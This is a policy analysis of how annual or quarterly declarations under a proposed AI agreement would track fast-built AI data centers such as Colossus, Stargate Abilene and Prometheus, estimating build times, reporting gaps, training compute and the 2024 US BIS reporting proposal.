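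OpenAI expected Lordstown to be running in 2026. Epoch AI now forecasts March 2027, a date it derives from OpenAI's remark that Lordstown and Milam together could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months. Since Epoch doesn't expect Milam to meet that deadline, its date for Lordstown may be optimistic too.

The New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, is the largest of the six. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents there, five times the capacity of Abilene. Its buildings may be ready before its power supply. Gentin (2026), in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*, reported that the developers had not started on the site's own power grid because they were waiting for an air-quality permit. xAI ran its turbines without waiting for one. Trouble supplying gas to the New Mexico site's fuel cells could also delay it by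 a year or two, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited in ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), a Russian trade report.

OpenAI has still kept adding capacity. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that the company leased the campus from SoftBank's energy subsidiary in August 2026. The 10-gigawatt campus is roughly as large as all seven sites combined.

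### Amazon, Meta and two Chinese campuses

Other companies also open their campuses in stages, but the stages vary a good deal in size. The table lists five more sites alongside Abilene, with Colossus 2 included for comparison.

| Site | Build time of first phase | Days between later phases | H100-equivalents added per phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 483 days | 89, 150, 110, 52 (last one forecast) | 127,000 to 255,000 |
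| New Carlisle (Amazon) | About 13 months from visible foundations | 183, 90, 210 (last one forecast) | 130,000 to 300,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | At least 135 days | 96, 40, 80, 10 | 80,000 to 320,000 |
| Zhangbei (Alibaba), a refit | 421 days | 108 | 16,000 |
| Ulanqab (Envision) | Start date unknown | One phase so far | 48,000 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 233 days | 169, 70 | 278,000 to 556,000 |

Amazon built its New Carlisle campus, in Indiana, for Anthropic. The campus has many fairly small buildings, and several open at a time. Epoch AI's data show nothing running there on 10 May 2025 and about 300,000 H100-equivalents on 23 June, 44 days later. Sixteen buildings were running by March 2026, averaging about 43,000 H100-equivalents each, so the first phase was equivalent to about seven buildings.

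The sixteen buildings at New Carlisle took 22 months from when several foundations were visible, according to the database copy that Globaia published. Counting back from March 2026 puts that point in May 2024, about thirteen months before the first phase opened. Land clearing must have begun earlier, so the true build time is longer than the table shows. Buildings 17 and 18 were originally due in June 2026, but Epoch AI later moved the date to 19 October, using a rule of thumb for how long a building takes to start up after its roof is finished.

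Meta took a different approach at Prometheus, its campus in Ohio, where it put some of the chips in tent-like halls that are quicker to erect than ordinary buildings. Epoch AI's figures cover the whole campus, so they don't show how much time the tents saved. In those figures, the campus went from nothing running on 20 September 2025 to about 760,000 H100-equivalents by 28 May 2026, 250 days later. The build time of the first phase is a lower limit, because the data begin on 1 June 2025 and work may have started well before that. The ten-day gap between two large phases probably reflects when new evidence reached Epoch AI, since the phases are unlikely to have opened so close together.

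Alibaba adapted its campus at Zhangbei, in northern China, for its present chips. In July 2024 the company began fitting new chillers to three existing buildings, and by 17 September 2025 they appeared to be running. Three more followed in January 2026. A refit like this involves no land clearing or new roofs, so an outsider watching for those signs would miss it.

The six Zhangbei buildings together have 169 megawatts of IT power but only about 32,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what one 103-megawatt building at Abilene holds. They contain H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for the campus was 130,000 H100-equivalents, so the number depends heavily on which chips are inside.

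Epoch AI lists the Envision Galaxy campus at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, as newly operational on 1 November 2026 with 118 megawatts, but its list does not include when work began. Neither Chinese site's record supports the idea that Chinese developers build much faster than American ones, although two sites are far too few to settle the question.

### How long a campus takes to reach one gigawatt

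A common yardstick for large campuses is 1 gigawatt of total power, including cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt, counting the combined power of all the buildings on a campus. The low figure was xAI's own projection of 12 months for Colossus 2.

The range relied on forecasts, some of which proved too optimistic. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 gigawatt in February 2026. Total power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, so by Epoch AI's later figures the site passed 1 gigawatt between April and June, no more than 472 days (1.3 years) after land clearing.

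Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass the mark in July 2026. Six buildings together draw about 0.9 gigawatts, so the campus could pass it only when building 7 or 8 opened. If that happened in November, Abilene took about 2.4 years to pass the mark.

Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is near the slow end of the range. Land clearing began on 14 July 2023, according to the data that Globaia copied, and the first building opened on 16 April 2026. All 369 megawatts of the building's IT power came online at once. A second building of the same size, forecast for February 2027, would bring the campus to roughly 1 gigawatt in total, 3.6 years after land clearing began.

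It is hard to tell how much of this time developers lose to waiting for a grid connection, because Epoch AI dates the equipment it can see but does not separate waiting for power from other work. At Abilene, the time lost looks small. In January 2026, Epoch AI expected building 3 to start up in about three months, and it now puts the start in late May. Even if the unfinished substation caused the whole delay, which is uncertain, it accounts for about five weeks of the sixteen months, or less than a tenth.

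At SAT14, a Microsoft data center in San Antonio, the first two halls were finished but had to wait for power until the substation was ready, around July 2024. At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, by contrast, Globaia's copy lists new power stations as entering service in December 2026, thirteen months before the first computers are due to run.

The wait for a grid connection also affects how developers design a campus. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will generate their own power from natural gas to avoid that wait, according to Epoch AI, which expects this to save time but raise costs. At the Michigan site, where the utility will supply all the power, Epoch AI bases its forecast on the utility's timetable. Full supply is due in December 2027 but could come up to a year later.

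### The build time of a site and of a phase

"Build time" on a campus like Abilene can mean the time until the first building opens, the time until the last one opens, the time each building takes, or the interval between openings. If each of *n* buildings takes B days and the developer starts a new one every *s* days, the first opens after B days and the last after B + (*n* − 1)*s* days. Abilene's first building opened after 483 days and its eighth around day 884. Each building took perhaps sixteen months, and *s* averaged 57 days ((884 − 483) ÷ 7).

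A site's build time determines when it should first appear in a declaration. After that, its entry goes out of date each time a building opens. A state that declared Abilene as it stood at the end of 2025 would have listed two buildings in operation, but by late May there were four.

The slow construction of each building gives inspectors an advantage they would not have at xAI's sites, because a building that takes sixteen months cannot be started and finished between two annual reference dates. At the end of 2025, the remaining six buildings at Abilene were all unfinished, and a declaration that listed unfinished buildings individually would have included all six.

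An agreement would also have to define a site. Epoch AI treats buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers. It counts Shackelford separately from Abilene, which is 20 kilometers away, although OpenAI uses both. Microsoft has taken over a planned 900-megawatt expansion beside the Abilene campus, and Epoch AI lists that separately too. Depending on the agreement's definition, the expansion would be either a new site with its own first declaration or another phase of an existing site.

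The last stage of a phase can be short, even on open land. Oracle began delivering racks to building 1 at Abilene in June 2025, and the building was fully running by late September. Epoch AI considers three months enough to install the building's 50,000 Nvidia processors. A company that kept a finished building empty, with power and cooling in place, could therefore add about 127,000 H100-equivalents in roughly three months with almost no visible construction.

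## How much computing power an annual declaration can miss

How much warning an annual declaration gives of a new AI data center depends on the build time (B), the reporting interval (T) and the filing delay (L). A simple model combining them assumes that states must declare a site once physical work has begun, even if nothing is running there yet. It also assumes that construction is equally likely to start on any day of the year, and that everyone files honestly on the last permitted day.

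### The chance of advance notice

xAI's own count for Colossus 1, 122 days, makes a convenient example. A project of that length is still under construction on 31 December only if work began in the last 122 days of the year. If work began on any of the other 243 days, the site went from first work to operation without a reference date in between, and no declaration will ever describe it as under construction. The chance of that is 243 in 365, or 67%. The general formula is 1 − B/T. It falls to zero once B reaches T, because a project that lasts a whole year can't avoid 31 December.

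A declaration gives advance notice only if it arrives before the machines start running. Because it arrives L days after its reference date, that date must fall at least L days before start-up, within the first B − L days of construction. The chance of advance notice is therefore (B − L)/T. It is zero if B is shorter than L, and 100% if B is at least T + L. If L is 90 days, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, a 122-day project has 32 such days, so the chance is 32 in 365, or 9%.

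In the remaining quarter of cases, 31 December falls in the last 90 days of construction. The declaration then describes a building site, but the cluster is already operating by the time the declaration arrives.

The table applies the formulas to build times from the construction records. The 135-day column uses the 15 May deadline for nuclear sites.

| Build time (B) | Example | No reference date during construction | Notice before start-up, L = 90 | Notice before start-up, L = 135 | Average days running undeclared, L = 90 |
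|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 days | First cluster at Colossus 2, by SpaceX's count | 75% | 0.3% | 0% | 182 |
| 122 days | Colossus 1, by xAI's count | 67% | 9% | 0% | 152 |
| 233 days | Colossus 2, from land clearing | 36% | 39% | 27% | 68 |
| 421 days | Alibaba's refit at Zhangbei | 0% | 91% | 78% | 2 |
| 483 days | First building at Abilene | 0% | 100% | 95% | 0 |

The last column shows how long a cluster runs before the first declaration that lists it arrives, with zero for a site declared before it starts running. This wait is longest, at T + L − B days, when construction starts just after a reference date. It shortens by a day for each day later that construction starts, until it reaches zero. The average wait is therefore (T + L − B)² ÷ 2T for any B between L and T + L.

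With a 90-day filing delay, a project that takes less than 90 days can never be declared before it starts up, and only one that takes 455 days or more is certain to be. Abilene's first building took four weeks longer than that. Under the nuclear deadline the threshold rises to 500 days, so even that building could have started up to 17 days before its declaration arrived.

Real builders can beat these averages because they choose when to start. A company or government that knew the reference date could begin work on 1 January without breaking any rule. Any project that took less than a year would then never appear in a declaration as under construction, and a data center built in 122 days could operate for 333 days before its declaration arrived.

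The assumption about unfinished sites matters even more than the timing. If states had to declare only sites in operation, declarations would never give inspectors advance notice of a site, however long it took to build. The first declaration would arrive between 90 and 455 days after start-up, and about 270 days after on average. Abilene's first building would have run for 186 days before a declaration on 31 March 2026 listed it, not much less than Colossus 1.

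### What the declarations would have shown

Colossus 1 went from first visible work to 100,000 chips between 24 April and 2 September 2024, so the 31 December reference date did not fall during construction. A declaration due on 31 March 2025 would have arrived after the cluster had been running for 210 days, and one due on 15 May after 255 days. Its main figure would also have been out of date, because it would have given the 31 December total, which was 100,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's dates, and the site had doubled to 200,000 on 17 February.

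Colossus 2 also went from land clearing to a running cluster within one calendar year, between 28 February and 19 October 2025. The first declaration, due on 31 March 2026, would have come 163 days after start-up and listed 278,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the site's capacity doubled six days after that deadline and doubled again by 15 June, to four times the declared figure. The next declaration would not be due until 31 March 2027. If the third building opens in February as forecast, the site will have 6.6 times its last declared capacity just before that deadline.

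These results depend on start-up dates that could be wrong. Epoch AI expects its dates for record-setting sites to be within three months of the truth about 80% of the time, and allows six months for other sites. The date for Colossus 1 is supported by Musk's announcement, while the date for Colossus 2 relies more on satellite images. If Colossus 2 started up three months later than estimated, on 19 January 2026, a reference date did fall during its construction. The declaration would still have arrived 71 days after start-up, too late to give notice.

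Some other dates are even rougher. When Epoch AI has no better evidence of when a building started up, it adds 150 days to the date the roof was finished. It uses a later date if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then.

Abilene is the case in which an annual declaration would have revealed the site in time. Crews began clearing land on 31 May 2024, so a declaration describing the end of that year would have listed the site by 31 March 2025. Inspectors would then have had 179 days to arrange a visit and install equipment before the first building started up. But the campus would later have outgrown its declared capacity. By 10 September 2026 it had three times its capacity at the end of 2025, and by now it probably has four times, if the last two buildings opened roughly when Epoch AI expected.

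Two other large campuses show how much this problem varies between sites.

| Site | H100-equivalents on 31 December 2025 | Later in 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 278,000 | 1,112,000 (15 June) | 4.0 |
| Stargate Abilene | 255,000 | 764,000 (10 September) | 3.0 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 92,000 | 760,000 (28 May) | 8.3 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 470,000 | 690,000 (23 March) | 1.5 |
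| All four | 1,095,000 | 3,326,000 | 3.0 |

The ratio for Prometheus is the least certain. Epoch AI raised its estimate for the campus from 92,000 to about 410,000 on 18 January 2026, and some of the added capacity was probably running before the end of December. If all of it was, the ratio is about 1.9. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, an industry expert said that one of the tent-like halls and five ordinary buildings there, which Epoch had assumed were for AI, were not. Epoch then cut the campus's projected final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million. An honest declaration, even a late one, would have settled what was in those buildings.

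Together the four campuses added about 2.2 million H100-equivalents that would not have appeared as operating in the latest declaration. For comparison, all the sites in Epoch AI's database had 5.2 million in operation at the end of March 2026. If the declaration had included the planned capacity of unfinished buildings, other governments would have expected much of this growth, but they still wouldn't have known when each building started operating.

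### How far the largest site outgrows its last declared figure

The four campuses are large and grew quickly, so they may exaggerate the general problem. A broader measure is the size of the world's largest AI data center at any given time. Epoch AI found that this size has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 started up, a 3.3-fold increase each year.

The figures in a declaration are L months old when it arrives and T + L months old just before the next one arrives. If the record doubles every seven months, it is by then 2^((T + L)/7) times the last declared figure. For an annual declaration with a three-month filing delay, that is 2^(15/7), or about 4.4 times. Even on the day a declaration arrives, the record has grown by about a third since the reference date. With the 15 May deadline, the largest ratio rises to about 5.1.

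The growth rate comes from only ten record-holding measurements, each with its own error. Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations that varied the capacities and dates at random, and most gave growth by a factor of 2.3 to 5.1 a year. Over fifteen months, growth at those rates would be a factor of 2.8 to 7.7.

The formula can also be compared with what happened. On 31 December 2024 the largest site was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Fifteen months later, just before the next declaration was due, the largest was New Carlisle, with 690,000. The computing power of the largest site had grown by a factor of 6.9, well above the trend.

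The following fifteen months will probably bring slower growth. New Carlisle held the record at the end of 2025 with 470,000, and Colossus 2 passed 1.1 million in June 2026. Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If the record is unchanged at the end of March 2027, it will be 2.4 times the declared figure. But Epoch AI later forecast that Colossus 2 itself would reach 1.82 million in February 2027, which would raise the ratio to 3.9.

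A plateau in the size of the largest site does little to prevent underestimates if it ends between two declarations. Suppose the largest site still has 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Epoch AI forecasts 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion campus by 1 January 2028, but the declaration describing the end of 2027 would not be due until March 2028. At the start of 2028, a government relying on declarations would therefore underestimate the computing power of the largest operating site by a factor of 3.3.

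Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a country's computing power grew at that rate, a complete count of its chips would go out of date about as fast as the figure for the largest site.

More recent data suggest slightly slower growth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total capacity came to grow at the same rate, it would be about 3.1 times the last declared figure just before a new declaration arrived.

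### How much training fits into the gap

These delays would matter to inspectors under an AI agreement mainly because of what developers could train in the meantime. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so it is fair to assume that H100s average 40% of their top 16-bit speed of 990 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.4 × 10^24 operations a day (990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 100,000 × 86,400). They would perform about 7 × 10^26 operations over the 210 days before a declaration listed Colossus 1.

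This estimate leaves out the second 100,000 chips. If they worked at the same rate from 17 February 2025, the total by 31 March would rise to 8.6 × 10^26. Training with 8-bit numbers could increase it further. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed in their estimates of training costs, which would mean each H100 does two and a half times as much work.

Laws in force set higher thresholds than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and they impose duties on developers rather than bans. The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law applies above 10^26 operations.

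Estimates for individual models are less exact. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but labels the figure speculative. Its summary of findings, which predates the newest models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes New York Times figures that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27, or 50 million times the figure for the first GPT model. That multiple works out to about 9 × 10^26.

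| Threshold or model | Operations | Time on 100,000 H100s at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision under the draft treaty | 10^22 | 4 minutes |
| Ban under the draft treaty | 10^24 | 7 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 3 days |
| California law | 10^26 | 29 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 44 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 146 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 × 10^26 | 263 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that the cluster would reach the limit in less than three hours, assuming the chips run at full speed. Either way, the developer would break the limit on the first day. In 210 days, the cluster could do about 700 times as much computing as the limit allows.

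xAI's training of Grok 3 supports the calculation. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3 as the first model in its data whose training used more than 10^26 operations. xAI trained it on Colossus 1 and released it in February 2025, before an annual declaration would have listed the cluster.

The first cluster of Colossus 2, at 278,000 H100-equivalents, could have performed still more operations, about 1.5 × 10^27, in the 163 days before 31 March 2026. That is more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later that year.

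A cluster of 100,000 H100s that took 122 days to build would run for 152 days on average before its declaration arrived. In that time it could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations, enough to train Grok 4.

Reaching these totals would require every chip to work on one training run from the first day. Developers also use their chips for experiments and for answering users' requests, and a new cluster loses time to faults in its first weeks. Even if these other uses and faults halved the output, Colossus 1 could have performed about 3.6 × 10^26 operations in the 210 days, several times the California threshold.

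A developer also has little reason to train for much longer than the gap lasts. Algorithms and chips improve so quickly that a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake a very long run. Epoch AI estimates that runs become uneconomic beyond about nine months, with a range of roughly six to fourteen. The gap at Colossus 1 was 210 days, or about seven months. The longest possible gap for a 122-day build is 333 days, or nearly eleven months, so a developer who started building just after a reference date could finish a nine-month run before the cluster appeared in a declaration.

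If a government mainly wants to know who leads in AI, missing a cluster of a given size matters less each year. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and projects around 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. With that growth, a cluster of 100,000 H100s is no longer exceptional, but missing one matters as much as before if the government is enforcing a fixed legal limit.

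### Whether a cheating state would build the same way

All three main cases are commercial projects in the United States, and their owners publicized them. Colossus 1 was publicly announced 89 days before it started up, so nobody needed a declaration to find out about it. The dates show how long a lawful project can stay off an official list, but not how long a government could keep a data center secret.

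A state that meant to hide a site would leave it out of every declaration, so T and L would not matter in that case. An accurate annual list would still help other states, because any large data center missing from it would be suspicious once the site was old enough to have been declared. With a 90-day filing delay, an analyst could have to wait up to fifteen months after seeing the first work on a site to be sure that its omission was a violation.

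The American cases are a better guide to a state that plans to use the gap. Such a state could order its chips in advance, start building in January, do a banned training run and then file an accurate declaration fifteen months after work began. It would break the limit on training but not the reporting rules. It wouldn't need to hide the site from its neighbors or its equipment suppliers, so it could build much as xAI did.

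A secret project would probably take longer, because a government trying to avoid attention couldn't openly lease cooling units and gas turbines as xAI did. It would have to buy them through other channels, disguise them or do without. The added time is unknown because there is no public record of a large secret AI cluster. A longer build would give intelligence agencies more time to notice the site, but the government could still leave it out of its declarations.

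Most countries also lack the chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is about 78,000 H100-equivalents if Colossus 2 had 1.1 million at the time. A rival to the largest American sites would be hard to assemble in secret with so few chips.

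A cluster less powerful than Colossus 2 could also break the limits in the draft treaty. If Huawei's chips were half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, and ran at the same 40% of their 16-bit speed, a site the size of Horinger would pass 10^24 operations in about nine hours and 10^26 in a little over five weeks.

Chips can also reach a country without appearing in official sales figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the gap as consistent with smuggling more than $3 billion worth of chips. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $3 billion would buy roughly 96,000, nearly enough for the first stage of Colossus 1. The real number is probably lower, since smugglers charge extra and servers contain other parts. The chips may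 also have gone to many buyers.

Slow builds outnumber fast ones in the American record. Annual declarations with a 90-day filing delay would have given notice of the first phases at Abilene, New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin before they started up, and of Alibaba's refit at Zhangbei. Among the large sites with usable start dates, only xAI's two would have started up unannounced. An annual schedule would therefore have worked for most of these sites, at least until they expanded.

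Smaller sites can go up quickly without xAI's methods. At Dalton, Georgia, the cloud company CoreWeave uses a 28-megawatt building with about 32,000 H100-equivalents. The building went from bare ground to announced completion in about five months. In the data that Globaia copied from Epoch AI, the ground was clear in May 2025, most of the roof was on by late August, and the developer announced completion around October. Land clearing may have begun earlier, and Epoch AI confirmed the building as operational only in February 2026. At 40% use, a cluster of that size would pass the draft treaty's 10^24 limit in less than a day.

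## What quarterly reports would catch

Quarterly reports would cut the reporting interval (T) from 365 days to about 91. Any project that takes longer than that would be under construction on at least one reference date, so a builder could no longer fit a 122-day project like Colossus 1 between two reference dates. The filing delay (L) would determine whether other governments heard of the project before it started running.

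As in the annual case, the chance of advance notice is (B − L)/T, capped at 100%. With a 60-day filing delay, quarterly reports would give advance notice of a 122-day project in 62 of 91 cases, or 68%. With a 30-day delay, they always would.

| Build time (B) | Notice before start-up, L = 60 | L = 30 | L = 15 | Longest time running unreported, L = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days (second cluster at Colossus 2, by SpaceX's count) | 4% | 37% | 54% | 87 days |
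| 91 days (first cluster at Colossus 2, by SpaceX's count) | 34% | 67% | 84% | 60 days |
| 122 days (Colossus 1, by xAI's count) | 68% | 100% | 100% | 29 days |
| 233 days (Colossus 2, from land clearing) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 days |

Notice is certain only if the build time is at least T + L, so cutting a day from either the reporting interval (T) or the filing delay (L) lowers that threshold by a day. For very short projects, the filing delay matters more. A monthly report with a 60-day delay would give notice of a 64-day build only 13% of the time. A quarterly report with a 30-day delay would do so 37% of the time, with a third as many filings.

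Even when a report is certain to arrive before start-up, it can arrive very shortly before. With a 30-day filing delay, the report on a 122-day project arrives between 1 and 92 days before start-up, with an average of about 46. If inspectors need 30 days to arrange a visit and install their equipment, the chance that they are ready in time falls from 100% to 68%, the same drop that another month of filing delay would cause.

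If construction starts just after a reference date, a data center built in 122 days could still run unreported for up to 29 days under quarterly reporting with a 60-day delay, compared with 333 days under the annual schedule. In 29 days, 100,000 H100s could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

Going by the dates in the construction records, quarterly reports with a 60-day delay would have worked well for xAI's first two sites. The report describing 30 June 2024 would have arrived on 29 August, four days before Colossus 1 reached 100,000 chips but 18 days after its first hall started running with 25,000. With a 30-day delay, it would have arrived 12 days before that hall opened. The first report on Colossus 2 would have arrived on 30 May 2025, 142 days before start-up, while the annual declaration would have arrived 163 days after start-up.

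### How far the figures would fall behind

Quarterly figures would also be less out of date. If the largest site doubles in size every seven months, and reports come every three months with a two-month delay, the site could reach up to 2^(5/7), or about 1.6, times its last declared size, compared with 4.4 times under annual reporting. Given the uncertainty in the growth rate, the quarterly maximum is between about 1.4 and 2.0.

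Epoch AI's timeline of the largest sites fits this estimate. The table shows, in H100-equivalents, the largest site on each reference date and the largest just before the following quarter's report would have arrived.

| Reference date | Largest site that day | Next quarter's report due | Largest site just before then | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Colossus 1, 100,000 | 1 March 2025 | Colossus 1, 200,000 | 2.0 |
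| 31 December 2024 | Colossus 1, 100,000 | 30 May 2025 | Colossus 1, 200,000 | 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Colossus 1, 200,000 | 29 August 2025 | New Carlisle, 300,000 | 1.5 |
| 30 June 2025 | New Carlisle, 300,000 | 29 November 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft), 370,000 | 1.2 |
| 30 September 2025 | New Carlisle, 300,000 | 1 March 2026 | Prometheus, 490,000 | 1.6 |
| 31 December 2025 | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 30 May 2026 | Prometheus, 760,000 | 1.6 |
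| 31 March 2026 | New Carlisle, 690,000 | 29 August 2026 | Colossus 2, 1,112,000 | 1.6 |

Even quarterly reports can lag far behind a fast-growing site. The report describing 31 March 2026 would have listed Colossus 2 with 278,000 H100-equivalents in operation. By 15 June the site had four times that, and the next report would not have arrived until 29 August, 75 days later. Filing within 30 days of the quarter's end would have shortened that wait to 45 days. Listing unfinished phases would have revealed the April doubling in advance, but perhaps not the June one, because crews were only starting to build its cooling array in April. If no other work on the June phase had started by 31 March, that phase was built entirely between two quarterly reference dates.

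### The nuclear precedent

The Additional Protocol pairs its annual updates with quarterly reports on trade. States report exports of certain equipment and reactor materials within 60 days of the end of each quarter (NNSA, 2020). A state with no such exports must report that it had none. The list covers items for enrichment, reprocessing and nuclear reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2017). AI chips resemble this equipment more than the plants that use it, because a few companies make the chips and their owners can move them.

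### The US proposal of September 2024

The closest anyone has come to quarterly reporting of AI clusters is a proposal by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The proposal, published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), would have carried out part of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which told the department to collect such information. BIS had already sent AI developers a one-time mandatory survey in January 2024.

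Two activities would have triggered a report: conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and acquiring or developing a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. Defining a cluster by its network avoids the question of how close two buildings must be to count as one site.

The speed threshold was less clear because the proposal didn't specify whether to measure speed on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The threshold corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit and about 50,000 at 8-bit, so the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 would have fallen just below it at 16-bit and well above it at 8-bit.

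Companies would have had to email their notices by the 15th of April, July, October and January, 15 days after each quarter ended. Each notice would also have had to identify reportable activities planned for the following six months. A company that had filed once but had nothing more to report would have had to confirm this each quarter, but could have stopped after seven confirmations in a row.

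The look-ahead would have given more early warning than the short deadline, because a company would have to report a cluster once it planned one, even before work began. Any cluster planned at least 91 days before start-up would have appeared in a notice before it started running. A 64-day build would have met that condition if the company had decided on it at least four weeks before work began.

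If the rule had been in force and had covered Colossus 1, xAI would have had to report the cluster by 15 July 2024, 49 days before all 100,000 chips were online. If xAI was already planning the cluster in mid-April, the deadline would have been 15 April, nine days before the first visible work. It is unclear how firm the plans were by then, since accounts of the project's start range from December 2023 to June 2024.

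Requiring companies to report their plans also mattered for training runs. A cluster just above the threshold, running at 40% utilization, could complete a reportable run in about 29 days, so a developer could start and finish one between two notices. Only a report of plans would have revealed the run beforehand. But BIS would have had to trust companies to report their intentions honestly, and intentions are harder to check than buildings. Plans also change, as the slipping dates at the Stargate sites show, so some notices would have announced clusters that opened late or not at all.

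After the notice, BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete response and seven days to provide any further clarification. If BIS had sent xAI its questions on 15 July, the answers would have been due on 14 August, three days after the first hall at Colossus 1 started up.

Most of the topics that BIS promised to ask about concerned how developers trained, protected and tested AI models. None specifically covered a cluster's location or total computing power, although the executive order required companies to report both. BIS could have added questions about them, but an arms-control inspectorate would want the location in the first notice.

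### What the industry objected to

BIS estimated that the new survey would affect at most 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours per company, or roughly eight weeks of one person's working time. The industry groups that responded in October 2024 thought the estimate was far too low.

CCIA, a trade group for internet and technology companies, made the most detailed objections in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024). It asked for reports every six or twelve months, 60 days to answer follow-up questions, and a way for companies to confirm that a cluster was still running without describing it again. SIIA, a software trade group, made similar requests in *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted only annual reports.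 It said each report would involve the teams that run the computers, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, as well as the lawyers who support them.

None of the three groups offered its own estimate of the hours. Even if the true figure were ten times what BIS expected, reporting would take fewer than two full-time staff per company, a small expense for businesses whose clusters cost billions of dollars. Much of the work the Chamber described concerns models, so a report limited to a cluster's location, chips, power and start date would need fewer teams. The operator should already have most of that information.

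The groups' preferred schedules would have made the reports much less useful for spotting new clusters. With the proposal's 15-day filing delay but no look-ahead, quarterly reports would always give advance notice of a 122-day build, while half-yearly reports would do so 59% of the time and annual reports 29% of the time.

Other criticisms were more persuasive. CCIA asked for a consistent method of measuring computing power, and the uncertainty over Colossus 1 shows why companies needed one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the proposal was unclear about whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already declared. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that computing thresholds could miss capable models and burden open-source projects. This argument is stronger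 against the training threshold than against a list of large clusters.

*Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, recommended going further than the rule, with more extensive quarterly reports, a registry of chips to track large collections of hardware, and a confidential channel for employees to report concerns. These additions would help because any reporting schedule relies on what companies choose to tell the government.

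### What became of the proposal

BIS had not finalized the rule by November 2024, according to the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025, according to the legal notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order. No final rule appears to have followed, so there is no evidence of how well companies would have complied or how BIS would have used the reports.

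Other US rules and proposals use longer intervals or serve different purposes. In autumn 2024, BIS created a program that lets approved overseas data centers receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. These centers must report their chip inventory every six months, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). A bill in Congress would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint annually, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

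### The costs of reporting more often

Four reports a year instead of one would give inspectors four times as many filings to check. CCIA warned that BIS would struggle to review so much information so quickly, and SIIA warned that the volume could make the reports less valuable. Both have an interest in fewer reports, but the concern is reasonable. If an AI inspectorate took a full year to carry out a first inspection, as the OPCW is allowed to do in some cases, receiving a report in August instead of the following March would rarely get inspectors into the building before the machines started.

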